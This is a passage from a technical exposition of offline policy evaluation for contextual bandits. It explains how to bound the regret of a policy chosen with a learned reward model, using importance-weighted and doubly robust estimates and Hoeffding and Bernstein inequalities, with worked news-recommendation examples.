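# Bounding the regret of a policy chosen with a learned reward model, using held-out logged data

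## Logged data, learned reward models and regret

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made by another rule. It is useful where trying a new rule on live users or patients is expensive or risky, as in advertising, news recommendation and medicine. A common way to create a new rule is to train a model to predict the reward from each possible action, then choose the action with the highest prediction. The model may be wrong, and its errors may be largest for the actions the new rule favours. Anyone considering deploying the rule needs to know how much reward they could lose by switching, and how well the existing records can determine this.

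### One decision, one reward

The standard mathematical setting is the contextual bandit, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan et al., 2014) describes as a series of rounds. In each round, the system first receives a context $x$, which is the information it has before acting, such as a visitor's age and location or the prompt someone typed to a language model. It then picks an action $a$ from a finite set and observes a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 for that action only.

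Contexts are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and actions do not affect later contexts. This last assumption separates the bandit from general reinforcement learning, where actions can affect what happens later. Dudík and colleagues give medical treatment as a case where the assumption often fails, because a treatment changes the patient's state at the next visit. The reward can be random even for a given context and action, so $r^*(x,a)$ denotes its true mean. A reward model $\hat r(x,a)$ is a learned function that predicts this mean.

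Take a news page that has ten candidate articles and room to feature one. The context is the visitor's profile, the action is the featured article, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so $r^*(x,a)$ is the probability that this kind of visitor clicks on this article. Suppose the page picks each article with probability one tenth, and that an engineer later wants to know how a new rule would have done on the same visitors:

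| Visit | Article shown | Probability of showing it | Click | Article the new rule would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |

Only the second visit offers direct evidence about the new rule. Visitor 1 did not click on article 3, and nobody knows whether that visitor would have clicked on article 7, because the page never showed it. Ordinary image classification does not have this problem, because any guess about a labelled picture can be checked against its label.

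Real logs have the same structure. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) uses about 40 million events from the front page of Yahoo!, where roughly 20 articles were candidates for the main position at any moment. Each event records the visitor's features, the displayed article and whether the visitor clicked.

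A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the context. A deterministic policy picks one action in each context, while a randomized policy assigns each action a probability, $\pi(a\mid x)$. The policy that chose the actions in the log is the logging policy, $\mu$. Randomness in the logging policy is valuable because if the page always showed article 3 to a certain kind of visitor, no number of records would show how those visitors respond to article 7. According to *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019), when the new policy and the logging policy systematically disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of contexts, any estimate of the new policy's performance can have a bias of order $\varepsilon$.

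The probabilities $\mu(a\mid x)$ matter as much as the rewards, and in practice they are easy to get wrong. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes for example that the system may store the wrong probability, or that business logic may override the chosen article so that the log holds the final article instead of the one the policy drew. A subtler failure occurs when something missing from the recorded context influenced both the action and the reward, as when a doctor chose a drug after noticing a symptom but did not record the symptom. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses this harder case, starting from the contextual bandit. The calculations below assume that the logging policy drew its action using the recorded context and nothing else that bears on the reward.

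### Value and regret

The value of a policy is its expected true reward, averaged over contexts and over the policy's own choices:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r^*(x,a)\Big].$$

For the news page this is the click rate per visit. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that someone has chosen, perhaps because a reward model rates it highly, and let $\pi_c$ be a comparison policy. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is

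$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi).$$

If the comparison policy gets clicks on 5.2 percent of visits and the chosen policy on 4.7 percent, the regret is 0.005, or five fewer clicks per thousand visits. A negative regret means the chosen policy is better. The natural comparison is often the system already in use, since a cautious operator would otherwise keep running it.

A more demanding standard compares $\hat\pi$ with the best policy in some class $\Pi$, for example all decision trees up to a certain size. The regret is then $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)$, which cannot be negative when $\hat\pi$ itself belongs to the class. If $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, the best one simply takes the action with the highest $r^*(x,a)$ in each context. With a smaller class, low regret says only that $\hat\pi$ is close to the best of that class, and the whole class may be poor. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini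 (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, define regret against an arbitrary comparison policy and then prove bounds that hold for each one in the class, the best included. (Work on systems that learn while they run usually adds regret up over all rounds. Here it is always an average per decision.)

### Two ways to estimate a policy's value

Nobody can compute $V(\pi)$ directly, because both $r^*$ and the distribution of contexts are unknown. Suppose there is a log of $n$ records $(x_i,a_i,r_i)$. The first method, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method, lets the reward model fill in the missing rewards:

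$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

For a deterministic policy, this is the average prediction for the articles the policy would have shown. It uses every visit, including visits 1 and 3 in the table, and never divides by a small probability, so it varies little from one log to the next.

The learned reward model's weakness is bias, an error that does not average out. Agarwal and Kakade give the example of a linear regression fitted to rewards that depend on the features in a strongly non-linear way. Its predictions stay wrong however much data is used to fit it. Choosing a policy by the model's predictions makes the bias worse. If all ten articles have a true click rate of 5 percent and the predictions scatter around that figure, the highest prediction will nearly always be above 5 percent, so a policy that picks the article with the highest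 prediction will look better than it is.

The other method leaves the reward model out and reweights the rewards that the log does contain:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

The ratio is the importance weight. In the table the new rule is deterministic, so its weight is $1/0.1=10$ on visit 2 and zero on the other two. The one matching visit counts as ten because the new rule's article appears in the log only about one time in ten.

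This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs that might have arisen equals the true value. The proof needs $\mu(a\mid x)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$, and takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,r\right]
&=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,r^*(x,a)\Big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r^*(x,a)\Big]\\
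&=V(\pi).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line averages over the logging policy's choice of action, the second cancels $\mu$, and the third is the definition of value. The argument doesn't require a model of the rewards.

Li and colleagues tested this kind of estimate against live traffic. Their method, replay, suits a log with uniformly random actions. It keeps the visits on which the policy would have shown the logged article, discards the rest, and averages the clicks. This is nearly the importance-weighted estimate, except that it divides by the actual number of matches instead of the expected number. They compared the result with the click rates of a policy that was serving live visitors over the same ten days in November 2009, and the two were very close, both article by article and day by day. This agreement was not guaranteed, because visitors in the live group kept seeing the same winning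 article, which breaks the independence assumption. The researchers had to count consecutive views of one article as a single visit. Agarwal and Kakade point out that such an estimate measures how the policy would have performed while the log was being collected, and that it predicts future performance only if the visitors and their tastes stay the same.

The price of unbiasedness is variance. The three visits in the table give an estimate of $10/3\approx 3.33$, for a click rate that cannot exceed 1. With more records the estimate settles down, but slowly. Agarwal and Kakade write its variance as

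$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2\sigma^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\mu\big[w\,r^*\big]\Big),$$

where $w$ is the importance weight and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the reward for a given context and action. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, trace the first term to noise in the reward and the second to the random draw of context and action. Both grow with the square of the weight. If the new rule's true click rate is 5 percent whatever the context, 10,000 uniformly random records give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, while running the rule live on 10,000 visitors would give about 0.2.

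The importance-weighted estimate is much less reliable when the logging policy rarely takes the action in question. Suppose the log shows a certain article once in a thousand visits, the new policy would always show it, and its true click rate is again 5 percent. Among 10,000 records, the article appears about ten times and gets half a click on average. About 61 percent of such logs contain no click on it, so the estimate is 0. Another 30 percent contain exactly one, so the estimate is 10 percent. The remaining logs give 20 percent or more. The average over all these logs is still 5 percent, as proved, but no single log gives that estimate. Gabbianelli and colleagues warn that this is especially harmful when searching for the best policy, because the search will pick out a rare action whose estimate is high by chance. The doubly robust estimate of Dudík and colleagues combines the two methods,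 using the reward model's predictions as a baseline and importance weights only to correct them.

### How far an average can stray

An unbiased estimate is right on average over possible logs, but an operator has only one log and so needs a concentration inequality. This inequality bounds by a small, stated $\delta$ the probability that the average of many independent quantities falls more than a stated distance from its expected value. The probability is over the random draw of the log, before the data are collected.

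Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, uses only the range of the quantities. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums of variables with different ranges. For the average $\bar X$ of $n$ independent variables, each confined to an interval of length $c$, it becomes

$$\Pr\big(\bar X-\mathbb{E}[\bar X]\ge t\big)\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{c^2}\right).$$

The same bound holds for errors in the other direction. Allowing for both and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

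$$\big|\bar X-\mathbb{E}[\bar X]\big|\le c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 10,000 live visits, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.0136. An upper bound on regret needs the inequality in only one direction, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ can replace $\ln(2/\delta)$, which lowers the figure to 0.0122. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand supplied some missing factors.

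For an importance-weighted estimate, $c$ is the largest possible weight. On the ten-article page, $c$ is 10, so the two-sided margin for 10,000 records grows from 0.0136 to 0.136. That margin of nearly 14 percentage points is about nineteen times the standard error worked out above and is useless for a click rate of 5 percent. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 1.8 million records. Agarwal and Kakade call the result remarkably crude, because one large weight sets the margin even if the two policies agree almost everywhere. Inequalities that also use the variance, such as Bernstein's and Freedman's, are often far tighter.

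Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the policy was fixed before anyone looked at the records. If an analyst evaluates a thousand policies on one log and reports the best, some of the thousand estimates will be too high by luck, and the winner is likely to be among them. The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are related. So if each of $M$ statements fails with probability at most $\delta/M$, all of them hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The 2 in the two-sided formula is already a small case of this, with one statement for each direction.)

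The margin grows slowly with the number of policies $M$, because $M$ enters only through a logarithm. For a thousand policies, 10,000 records, a range of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, each statement gets a failure probability of 0.00005, and the margin rises from 0.0136 for one policy to 0.0230. Slivkins explains that one record can be used to evaluate every policy that agrees with its action, so the policies do not each need a separate log.

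Together the two inequalities already give a simple regret bound. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest estimated value, let $\pi^*$ be the truly best one, and suppose every estimate in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Then

$$V(\pi^*)\le \hat V(\pi^*)+\varepsilon\le \hat V(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon\le V(\hat\pi)+2\varepsilon ,$$

where the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The regret is at most $2\varepsilon$. How useful this is depends on the weights and on the size of the class. With ten articles and a hundred kinds of visitor there are $10^{100}$ deterministic policies. At a range of 1, the margin for all of them together would be 0.108 with 10,000 records, which is large but still says something. At a range of 10 it is 1.08, more than the whole scale of rewards.

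### Why a small average prediction error is not enough

Testing the reward model directly avoids the problems with weights, but a small average error does not guarantee that a policy built on the model has low regret. The test uses a held-out log, meaning records that were not used to train the model, and measures how far the model's predictions are from the observed rewards.

A small average error on the log does not guarantee small regret. The average weights each action by how often the logging policy took it, while regret depends on the model's errors at the actions that $\hat\pi$ and $\pi_c$ would take. Suppose the page shows an article once in a thousand visits, and predictions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even if the model's prediction for that article is wildly wrong, it adds at most about 0.001 to the average absolute error. Yet a policy that follows the highest prediction may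 show that article to everyone. Dudík and colleagues attribute the problem to training the reward model, usually, without information about the policy it will later be used to evaluate. The model may therefore fit well for actions that policy never takes and badly for those it takes all the time. A longer log measures the average error more precisely, but still weights actions by the logging policy's choices.

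## Policies and reward model fixed before the held-out data

Weighting each of the reward model's errors by the difference in how often the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ and the comparison policy $\pi_c$ take that action gives a better test of the model than its average prediction error. In the simplest case, the analyst trains the reward model $\hat r$ and fixes both policies before looking at the held-out log. The held-out records then give a valid check on $\hat\pi$ however the analyst arrived at it, even if it follows the highest prediction in every context, which is the choice most exposed to the model's errors.

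### Splitting the regret

The regret averages, over contexts, the difference between the two policies' true mean rewards:

$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_c(a\mid x)-\hat\pi(a\mid x)\big)\,r^*(x,a)\Big].$$

Nobody knows $r^*$, but it always equals $\hat r+(r^*-\hat r)$. Substituting this gives

$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x)\big]}_{\text{predicted gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a(\pi_c-\hat\pi)(a\mid x)\,\big(r^*-\hat r\big)(x,a)\Big]}_{\text{error of the predicted gap}},$$

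where $g(x)=\sum_a(\pi_c-\hat\pi)(a\mid x)\,\hat r(x,a)$ is the gap that the model predicts in context $x$. The identity is exact, and it holds for any reward model, however bad. Computing $g(x)$ takes a context and no rewards at all. The observed rewards matter only for the second part.

The ten articles in the earlier example all have a true click rate of 5 percent. Suppose $\hat\pi$ shows whichever article has the highest prediction, and that this prediction averages 7 percent. The comparison policy always shows article 1, for which the predictions average 5 percent. The predicted gap is $0.05-0.07=-0.02$, so the model predicts that $\hat\pi$ does better by two percentage points. The model's error, $r^*-\hat r$, averages zero under the comparison policy and $-0.02$ under $\hat\pi$. The regret is the predicted gap plus the first error minus the second, or $-0.02+0-(-0.02)=0$, as it must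 be when all the articles are equally good.

The second part also shows which errors don't affect the gap. If the model overrates every article by three points for visitors on a phone, the gap stays the same, because each policy's probabilities add up to one and the differences between the two policies' probabilities therefore add up to zero. A model can be badly calibrated from one context to the next and still give the right gap, provided that it gets the differences between actions right. Errors at actions that both policies take with the same probability also have no effect.

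### The estimated error

To estimate the second part from the log, let the difference weight be

$$d(x,a)=\frac{\pi_c(a\mid x)-\hat\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)},$$

and let the residual be the observed reward minus the model's prediction for the logged action. The estimated error is the held-out average of their product:

$$\hat e=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d(x_i,a_i)\,\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

It is unbiased, by the same cancellation of $\mu$ that makes the importance-weighted estimate unbiased:

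$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\hat e]
&=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{(\pi_c-\hat\pi)(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,\big(r^*-\hat r\big)(x,a)\Big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a(\pi_c-\hat\pi)(a\mid x)\,\big(r^*-\hat r\big)(x,a)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The logging policy needs to give positive probability only to actions that the two policies take with different probabilities. If both would show a visitor the same article, the log does not need to contain that article. This requirement is weaker than the one for estimating the two policies' values separately.

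The first line treats $\hat r$, $\hat\pi$ and $\pi_c$ as functions that would have been the same whichever log had turned up. That is where the order of events matters. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states both halves of the condition: the reward model has to be independent of the evaluation data, for instance because it comes from a regression on a separate dataset, and so does the policy under evaluation. (A model trained on the same records partly fits their noise, which distorts the residuals.)

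Four visits to the ten-article page show the arithmetic. The page chose each article with probability 0.1.

| Visit | Article shown | Comparison policy's article | Chosen policy's article | Click | Prediction for the article shown | Difference weight | Weight × residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.06 | +10 | +9.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | −10 | +0.8 |
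| 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

On visit 2 the comparison policy's article did better than the model predicted, which is evidence of regret. On visit 3 the chosen policy's article did worse than predicted. This is also evidence of regret, and the two minus signs make the product positive. Visits 1 and 4 contribute nothing, because the policies agree on visit 1, and on visit 4 the page showed an article that neither policy would have picked.

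### A running example

In this example, the held-out log has $n=100{,}000$ records and ten actions, each taken with probability 0.1. Both policies are deterministic, and they disagree on 5 percent of contexts. The mean squared residual is 0.09, both overall and among the records with nonzero weight. A perfect reward model would have the same mean squared residual if every action succeeded 90 percent of the time, because the reward's variance would be $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. The total failure probability is 0.05.

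Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policies disagree on 5 percent of records, so the regret must lie between $-0.05$ and $0.05$, which gives a scale for judging any bound. The difference weight is non-zero only when the policies disagree and the logged action is one of the two they chose. This happens in $0.05\times0.2=1$ percent of records, or about 1,000 of them, where the weight is $+10$ or $-10$. The mean squared weight is therefore $0.01\times100=1$, and the standard error of $\hat e$ is at most $\sqrt{0.09/100{,}000}\approx0.00095$.

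Evaluating the policies on separate logs would be much noisier. Each policy's weight is 10 in a tenth of the records, so the weighted residuals alone give its estimate a standard error of about 0.003. The difference between the two estimates would then have a standard error of about 0.0042, more than four times the figure above. With a shared log, the noise from every context in which the policies agree cancels in the difference.

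Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, use this to compare a learnt recommendation policy with the one in production. They note that the difference between two values often has much lower variance than the values themselves, provided that the two policies have positive covariance, and they report better evaluation and learning in simulated, offline and online experiments. They also derive the additive correction that minimises the variance. Subtracting a constant from every reward introduces no bias, because the difference weight averages to zero. A reward model serves the same purpose with a correction that varies by context and action.

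### Doubly robust estimates

Adding the held-out average of the predicted gaps to the estimated error gives an unbiased estimate of the whole regret. Grouping the terms by policy gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i)+\hat e=\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi_c)-\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\hat\pi),$$

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

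The second formula is the doubly robust estimate of Dudík and colleagues. It reduces to the importance-weighted estimate when $\hat r=0$, and to the direct method when we drop the weighted residuals.

The name "doubly robust" refers to cases where nobody recorded the logging probabilities and the analyst has to estimate them. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) explains it with an opinion survey that some people ignore. One remedy is to use age, sex and income to estimate how likely each person is to respond, then give more weight to respondents of the kinds that rarely do. Another is to predict each missing answer from the same information. The doubly robust estimate combines the two, and it is unbiased if either model is right.

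The formula for the bias shows how this works. Let $\hat\mu$ be the estimated logging probability, $\varrho=\mu/\hat\mu$ the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, and $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$ the error of the reward model. In a given context, averaging one term of the estimate over the logged action and its reward gives

$$\sum_a\pi\,\hat r+\sum_a\mu\,\frac{\pi}{\hat\mu}\,(r^*-\hat r)=\sum_a\pi\,\big(r^*+\Delta-\varrho\Delta\big)=\sum_a\pi\,r^*+\sum_a\pi\,(1-\varrho)\,\Delta .$$

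The bias is the average of $(1-\varrho)\Delta$ over contexts and the policy's actions. It is zero if the reward model is exact ($\Delta=0$) or the probabilities are exact ($\varrho=1$). The bias of the direct method is the average of $\Delta$, and that of the importance-weighted estimate is the average of $(\varrho-1)r^*$.

Suppose an article has a true click rate of 5 percent and the model predicts 7 percent. The page showed the article with probability 0.08, but the analyst estimates 0.10, so $\varrho=0.8$. For a policy that always shows this article, the direct method is too high by 0.02 and the importance-weighted estimate is too low by 0.01. The doubly robust estimate is too high by only $0.2\times0.02=0.004$, because its error is the model's error multiplied by $1-\varrho$. If the analyst had estimated the probability at 0.02, then $\varrho$ would be 4 and the doubly robust estimate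 would be too low by $3\times0.02=0.06$, three times the direct method's error. Dudík and colleagues note that none of the three estimates is always the least biased.

For the regret, $\pi_c-\hat\pi$ replaces $\pi$ in the formula, so wrong probabilities cause no bias where the policies agree. Elsewhere the bias depends on $\Delta$, which is unknown, so a valid bound needs an extra allowance for this bias. The running example assumes that the probabilities are recorded accurately, which makes the allowance unnecessary. The reward model then has no effect on bias and serves only to reduce variance. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* also uses the reward model only for this purpose.

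How much it reduces the variance depends on the rewards. For a deterministic policy and known probabilities, the variance formula of Dudík and colleagues from 2011 becomes

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\Big]+\mathrm{Var}_x\big[r^*\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\,\Delta^2\Big]\Big),$$

with every quantity taken at the policy's own action and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the reward there. The three terms come from noise in the reward, from differences between contexts, and from the random choice of logged action. Only the last depends on the reward model. For the importance-weighted estimate, $r^{*2}$ stands in place of $\Delta^2$.

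With ten uniformly logged articles and a click rate of 5 percent in every context, the reward noise contributes 0.475 to the variance and the last term contributes 0.0225. A model that is off by two percentage points reduces the last term to 0.0036, which lowers the total by only about 4 percent because nearly all the variance comes from the clicks themselves. If every action instead succeeds 90 percent of the time, the importance-weighted total is 8.19, and a model that is off by ten percentage points reduces it to 0.99. A bad model can increase the variance. If it predicts 30 percent for articles with a click rate of 5 percent, the last term rises from 0.0225 to 0.56 and the total roughly doubles.

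Yin and colleagues conclude that a good reward model can improve the evaluation of a policy even when that same policy collected the log, so that every weight equals 1. The plain average of the observed rewards contains noise from the policy's own random choices, and the model can remove much of it. They add that no method beats importance weighting in the worst case when the space of contexts is large and nothing is assumed about the mean rewards.

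### From the held-out contexts to the population

The predicted gap in the identity is an average over the whole population of contexts, while the log contains only $n$ of them. With $\hat r$ and both policies fixed first, the numbers $g(x_1),\dots,g(x_n)$ are independent draws, and each lies between $-1$ and 1. Hoeffding's inequality with a range of 2 then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

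$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i)-\mathbb{E}_x[g(x)]\Big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

A regret bound that includes this step uses two statements, one about the predicted gap and one about the estimated error. In the running example each gets half of the total failure probability, so $\delta=0.025$ here, and the right-hand side is $\sqrt{2\ln(80)/100{,}000}\approx0.0094$ (0.0086 in the one-sided version). The two-sided value is almost a fifth of the largest regret possible in the example and about ten times the standard error of $\hat e$. That is large for the part of the calculation that involves no unknown rewards, and an analyst can avoid it in several situations.

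The most useful case is when $\hat\pi$ picks an action with the highest prediction in every context. No policy then has a higher predicted reward in any context, so $g(x)$ is never positive and neither is its population average. We can therefore drop the predicted gap and bound the regret by the second part of the identity. This step involves no randomness, so the whole failure probability of 0.05 is available for the estimated error.

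Leaving out the predicted gap discards the advantage that the model predicts for $\hat\pi$, but this seldom matters in the running example. The policies disagree on 5 percent of contexts, so the measured gap plus 0.0094 is below zero only if the model predicts an average advantage of more than about 0.19 on those contexts. An analyst who has reserved half the failure probability anyway can use the smaller of zero and the measured gap plus 0.0094, because both are valid whenever Hoeffding's bound holds.

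The condition must hold in each context separately, and common design choices can violate it. A small decision tree trained to choose the article with the highest prediction will sometimes choose another, and a policy that randomizes among the top three articles does so by design. An editor's veto on certain articles does not violate the condition if it applies to both policies, since $\hat\pi$ still chooses the remaining article with the highest prediction. If the veto applies only to $\hat\pi$, the comparison policy may show a vetoed article with a higher prediction, so $g(x)$ can be positive.

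Extra contexts can also tighten the bound. A news site may have millions of visitor profiles from periods when it did not randomize its articles or did not store the clicks. These profiles can't be used to estimate the error, but they are enough to compute $g(x)$. Averaging $g(x)$ over $N$ such contexts replaces $n$ by $N$ in the corresponding term of the bound, which falls from 0.0094 to 0.00094 when $N$ is 10 million. The analyst can also pool them with the $n$ held-out contexts, because the union bound does not require the two statements to be independent. But the extra contexts must come from the same population. If the profiles date from a season with different readers, collecting more of them will not remove the discrepancy.

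Statisticians use the same idea for data with ordinary labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines a small labelled sample, a large unlabelled sample and a prediction rule that is independent of both, and uses the labelled sample to estimate a "rectifier", a measure of the rule's error. *PPI++* (2023) takes the average true loss on the $n$ labelled points, adds the average loss computed from predictions on the $N$ unlabelled points, and subtracts the average loss computed from predictions on the labelled points. The result is unbiased because the last two averages have the same expected value. The estimated error $\hat e$ is a rectifier for logged decisions. It needs weights because a log records the reward of only one action per context, whereas a labelled point includes the full label.

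*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) starts from any well-behaved estimate based on the labelled points. Its rectifier is the change in some auxiliary quantity when it is computed from all the points instead of only the labelled ones. The paper guarantees that the estimate approaches a normal distribution as the samples grow. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this guarantee does not directly give a bound for a fixed $n$. *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses unlabelled records and surrogates for the missing outcomes in policy evaluation. Its estimate converges to the true value if either the reward predictions or the logging probabilities come from a correctly specified model.

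This issue does not arise if the operator only wants the new policy's regret on the 100,000 logged visits, because the log already contains all of their contexts. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2022) uses "regret" for rewards on the contexts that arrived and "pseudo-regret" for the average over the distribution of contexts. An operator who will deploy the policy on future visitors needs the population average. If no extra contexts are available and $\hat\pi$ does not maximize the predictions everywhere, the two-part bound for that average includes the full term of order $1/\sqrt n$.

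### One sum or two

The separate term is a product of the method of proof, since the doubly robust estimate of the regret is a single average. Each record contributes

$$Z_i=g(x_i)+d(x_i,a_i)\,\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big),$$

and one concentration inequality applied to the $Z_i$ covers contexts, actions and rewards together. Dudík and colleagues take this route for the value of one policy, with a theorem based on Freedman's inequality in which the variance between contexts sits under the same square root as everything else. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) also builds one number per record, which it calls a doubly robust pseudo-outcome, and bounds their mean with a confidence sequence, a set of intervals that all hold at once however long the log grows. It truncates the reward model's predictions at an adjustable level. At one extreme the numbers are plain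 importance-weighted rewards, and at the other they are the classic doubly robust terms.

In the running example, a single sum has a clear advantage. The variance of $Z_i$ has one part from the true gap between the policies in each context. This gap is zero in 95 percent of contexts and at most 1 in size elsewhere, so that part is at most 0.05. The weighted residuals add at most 0.09. The standard error of the whole estimate is therefore at most $\sqrt{0.14/100{,}000}\approx0.0012$, and contexts alone account for at most 0.0007. A confidence margin has to be a few times wider than a standard error, but 0.0094 for contexts alone is still far too much. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of $g$, which stays the same however rarely the policies disagree. (Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, can replace it and removes most of the excess.)

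Several published analyses nevertheless include a separate term for the randomness of the contexts. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) splits the error of a value estimate into bias, the noise that remains once the contexts are known, and "concentration of contexts". Hoeffding's inequality bounds the last of these by $\sqrt{x/(2n)}$, with failure probability $e^{-x}$. One of the paper's bounds covers a doubly robust estimate with a fixed reward model, where a small constant added to each logging probability keeps the weights from growing too large. The sample variance in that bound is computed from terms that include the model's prediction for each context, so differences between contexts widen the bound through the variance as well as through the separate term.

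In their experiments, the context term was less than a tenth of the term for the remaining noise. For the doubly robust bound on a synthetic problem with five actions, the two terms were 0.037 and about 0.41 with 5,000 records, and 0.018 and about 0.22 with 20,000. But these bounds are for the value of one policy, whose importance weights matter in every context. The difference between two similar policies has far less noise from weights, while the context term does not shrink with that noise. Subtracting two such value bounds would give a total context term of $2\sqrt{x/(2n)}=\sqrt{2x/n}$, the same as bounding the gap directly with a range of 2.

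Kuzborskij and colleagues also apply Hoeffding's inequality to a different quantity, the policy's true mean reward in each context, which nobody can compute. With the identity at the start, we apply it to the predicted gap, which anyone with the model can compute for any context. Only the second version lets an analyst drop the resulting term when $\hat\pi$ follows the highest predictions, or reduce it with unlabelled contexts. This is the main reason to keep two sums even though the result is looser in the general case.

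The same kind of term appears in related problems. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) studies sequences of $T$ decisions with partly hidden states. Its proof separates the sampling error from the error in the estimated value function. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error by $T\sqrt{\log(T/\zeta)/n}$, up to constants, except with probability at most $\zeta/T$. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026) analyses a policy that learns over $K$ rounds. It first replaces the total regret with its expected value, which adds $2\sqrt{2K\log(4/\delta)}$ to the bound. This step uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which allows each round to depend on earlier ones. Divided by $K$, the added term is exactly twice the context term derived above at the same failure probability.

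The estimated error still needs a margin, but the one from Hoeffding's inequality is too wide to be useful. In the running example, each product of difference weight and residual lies between $-10$ and $10$. With the other half of the failure probability, the inequality gives a margin of about 0.094, although the regret cannot exceed 0.05.

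## Variance bounds for the estimated error

Hoeffding's margin of 0.094 for the estimated error reflects only how large a product of difference weight and residual could be. In the running example, 99 percent of these products are exactly zero, so an inequality that uses their variance gives a margin about thirty times smaller.

### Bernstein's inequality

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent draws of a quantity with variance $v$ and values in an interval of length $c$. Bernstein's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

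$$\mathbb{E}[X]-\bar X\le\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{c\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The same bound holds in the other direction, and $\ln(2/\delta)$ covers both directions simultaneously. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) states this version for $c=1$ and derives it from a closely related inequality of Bennett's.

A quantity whose values lie in an interval of length $c$ has variance at most $c^2/4$. Substituting $c^2/4$ for the variance in the square-root term gives exactly Hoeffding's margin, so any smaller variance makes that term smaller. The range $c$ appears only in the other term, which falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

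In the running example, the variance is at most 0.09, although $c=20$ would allow a variance of 100. For a two-sided bound with $\delta=0.025$, the square-root term is 0.0028 and the range term is 0.0003, which gives a margin of 0.0031.

### What the variance depends on

The variance of a quantity is at most its mean square. For the product of difference weight and residual this gives

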